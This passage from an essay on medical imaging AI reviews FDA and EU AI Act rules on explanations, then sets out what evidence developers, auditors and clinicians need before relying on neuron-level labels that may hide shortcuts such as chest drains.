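Models that write whole reports may eventually face different tests. On 18 August, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices (FDA, 2026). According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering an approach modelled on how clinicians qualify. A device would first undergo benchmark tests of its knowledge, safety and communication, and the company would then confirm the device's performance in realistic clinical conditions. The paper is not guidance and does not bind the agency, but its emphasis is again on performance.

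The EU's AI Act goes further in its wording. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and act on it appropriately. Where applicable, the instructions must describe any technical means of explaining the output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, using any available interpretation tools, and to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A false explanation is unlikely to help anyone interpret an output correctly, so one could argue that these articles imply a duty to check whether explanations are faithful. But they don't state that duty, and they set no measure or threshold for faithfulness.

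Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them, but only for systems on a particular list. The list includes emergency patient triage but not diagnostic imaging in general. The right covers the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, which an organisation could probably explain without mentioning hidden units.

The duties in Articles 13 and 14 don't yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postpones the obligations in the chapter on high-risk systems, which includes both articles (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The European Parliament gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August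 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws. VinciWorks' *EU gives final green light to Omnibus AI reforms in regulatory shake-up* lists medical devices among the products with the later date.

### The evidence each use needs

Developers, auditors and clinicians can all use unit labels, but they need different evidence because their mistakes have different costs.

| Use | Most harmful error | Evidence needed first |
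|---|---|---|
| Looking for shortcuts during development | A shortcut gets the name of a disease, so nobody looks into it | The method finds some planted shortcuts |
| Auditing a finished system | A clean result for a system with a shortcut | Measured detection and false alarm rates on planted shortcuts, including faint ones |
| Showing a label beside a diagnosis | A false label supports a wrong diagnosis | Tests of that label on patients like those in the clinic, and a trial with clinicians |

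During development, false alarms do little harm. In *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, Zech looks at heatmaps for a network that detects enlarged hearts, reasoning that the network should be using the heart if it works correctly. If a heatmap highlights somewhere else, the developer has something to investigate, even if the fault turns out to be in the heatmap rather than the network. Similarly, if 30 of 40 suspicious unit labels are wrong, the developer has run 30 short experiments for nothing but found ten things worth knowing about. Reassuring labels are more dangerous because no one follows them up, so the developer shouldn't treat a list of sensible labels as evidence that the network is sound.

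An auditor who wants to conclude from a clean result that a classifier doesn't rely on a shortcut needs to know how often the method misses one. Suppose that 30% of the classifiers that companies submit rely on a serious shortcut, and that the audit catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the others. A clean result then lowers the chance of a shortcut from 30% to about 9%. If the audit catches only 20%, as it might when the shortcut is a slight blur, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 28%. Auditors should therefore also test performance directly, on patients from other hospitals and on any groups of patients that the labels suggest.

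A label on a clinician's screen needs the strongest evidence. In the first hospital, the drain unit would display "pneumothorax" on 100 films. Ninety of those patients have one, and the other ten have lungs that have re-expanded around a drain. If the classifier reports a pneumothorax in those ten because of the drain, the screen shows a wrong diagnosis and a wrong reason that supports it. The label is correct only in the 90 cases where the doctor doesn't need it, so it prevents no mistakes. For the 210 untreated patients, neither the alarm nor the label appears. The true label, "chest drain", would be more useful, because a radiologist who reads "pneumothorax, based on: chest drain" has a reason to look at the lung again.

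The *JAMA* study gives some reason to doubt that busy radiologists would look again. A trial could test this by randomising clinicians to predictions alone, predictions with verified labels, or predictions with plausible false labels, and including enough wrong predictions to measure how often clinicians correct them. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 65% in correct diagnoses on those cases, the trial would need about 1,470 readings per group. If each clinician read ten such cases, that would require nearly 150 clinicians per group, and more in practice because one person's readings tend to resemble each other. The *JAMA* study recruited more than 220 per group, so a trial of this size is feasible. Until someone runs one, a hospital would do better to show the diagnosis without unit labels, along with how well the system performs on patients like the one being treated.
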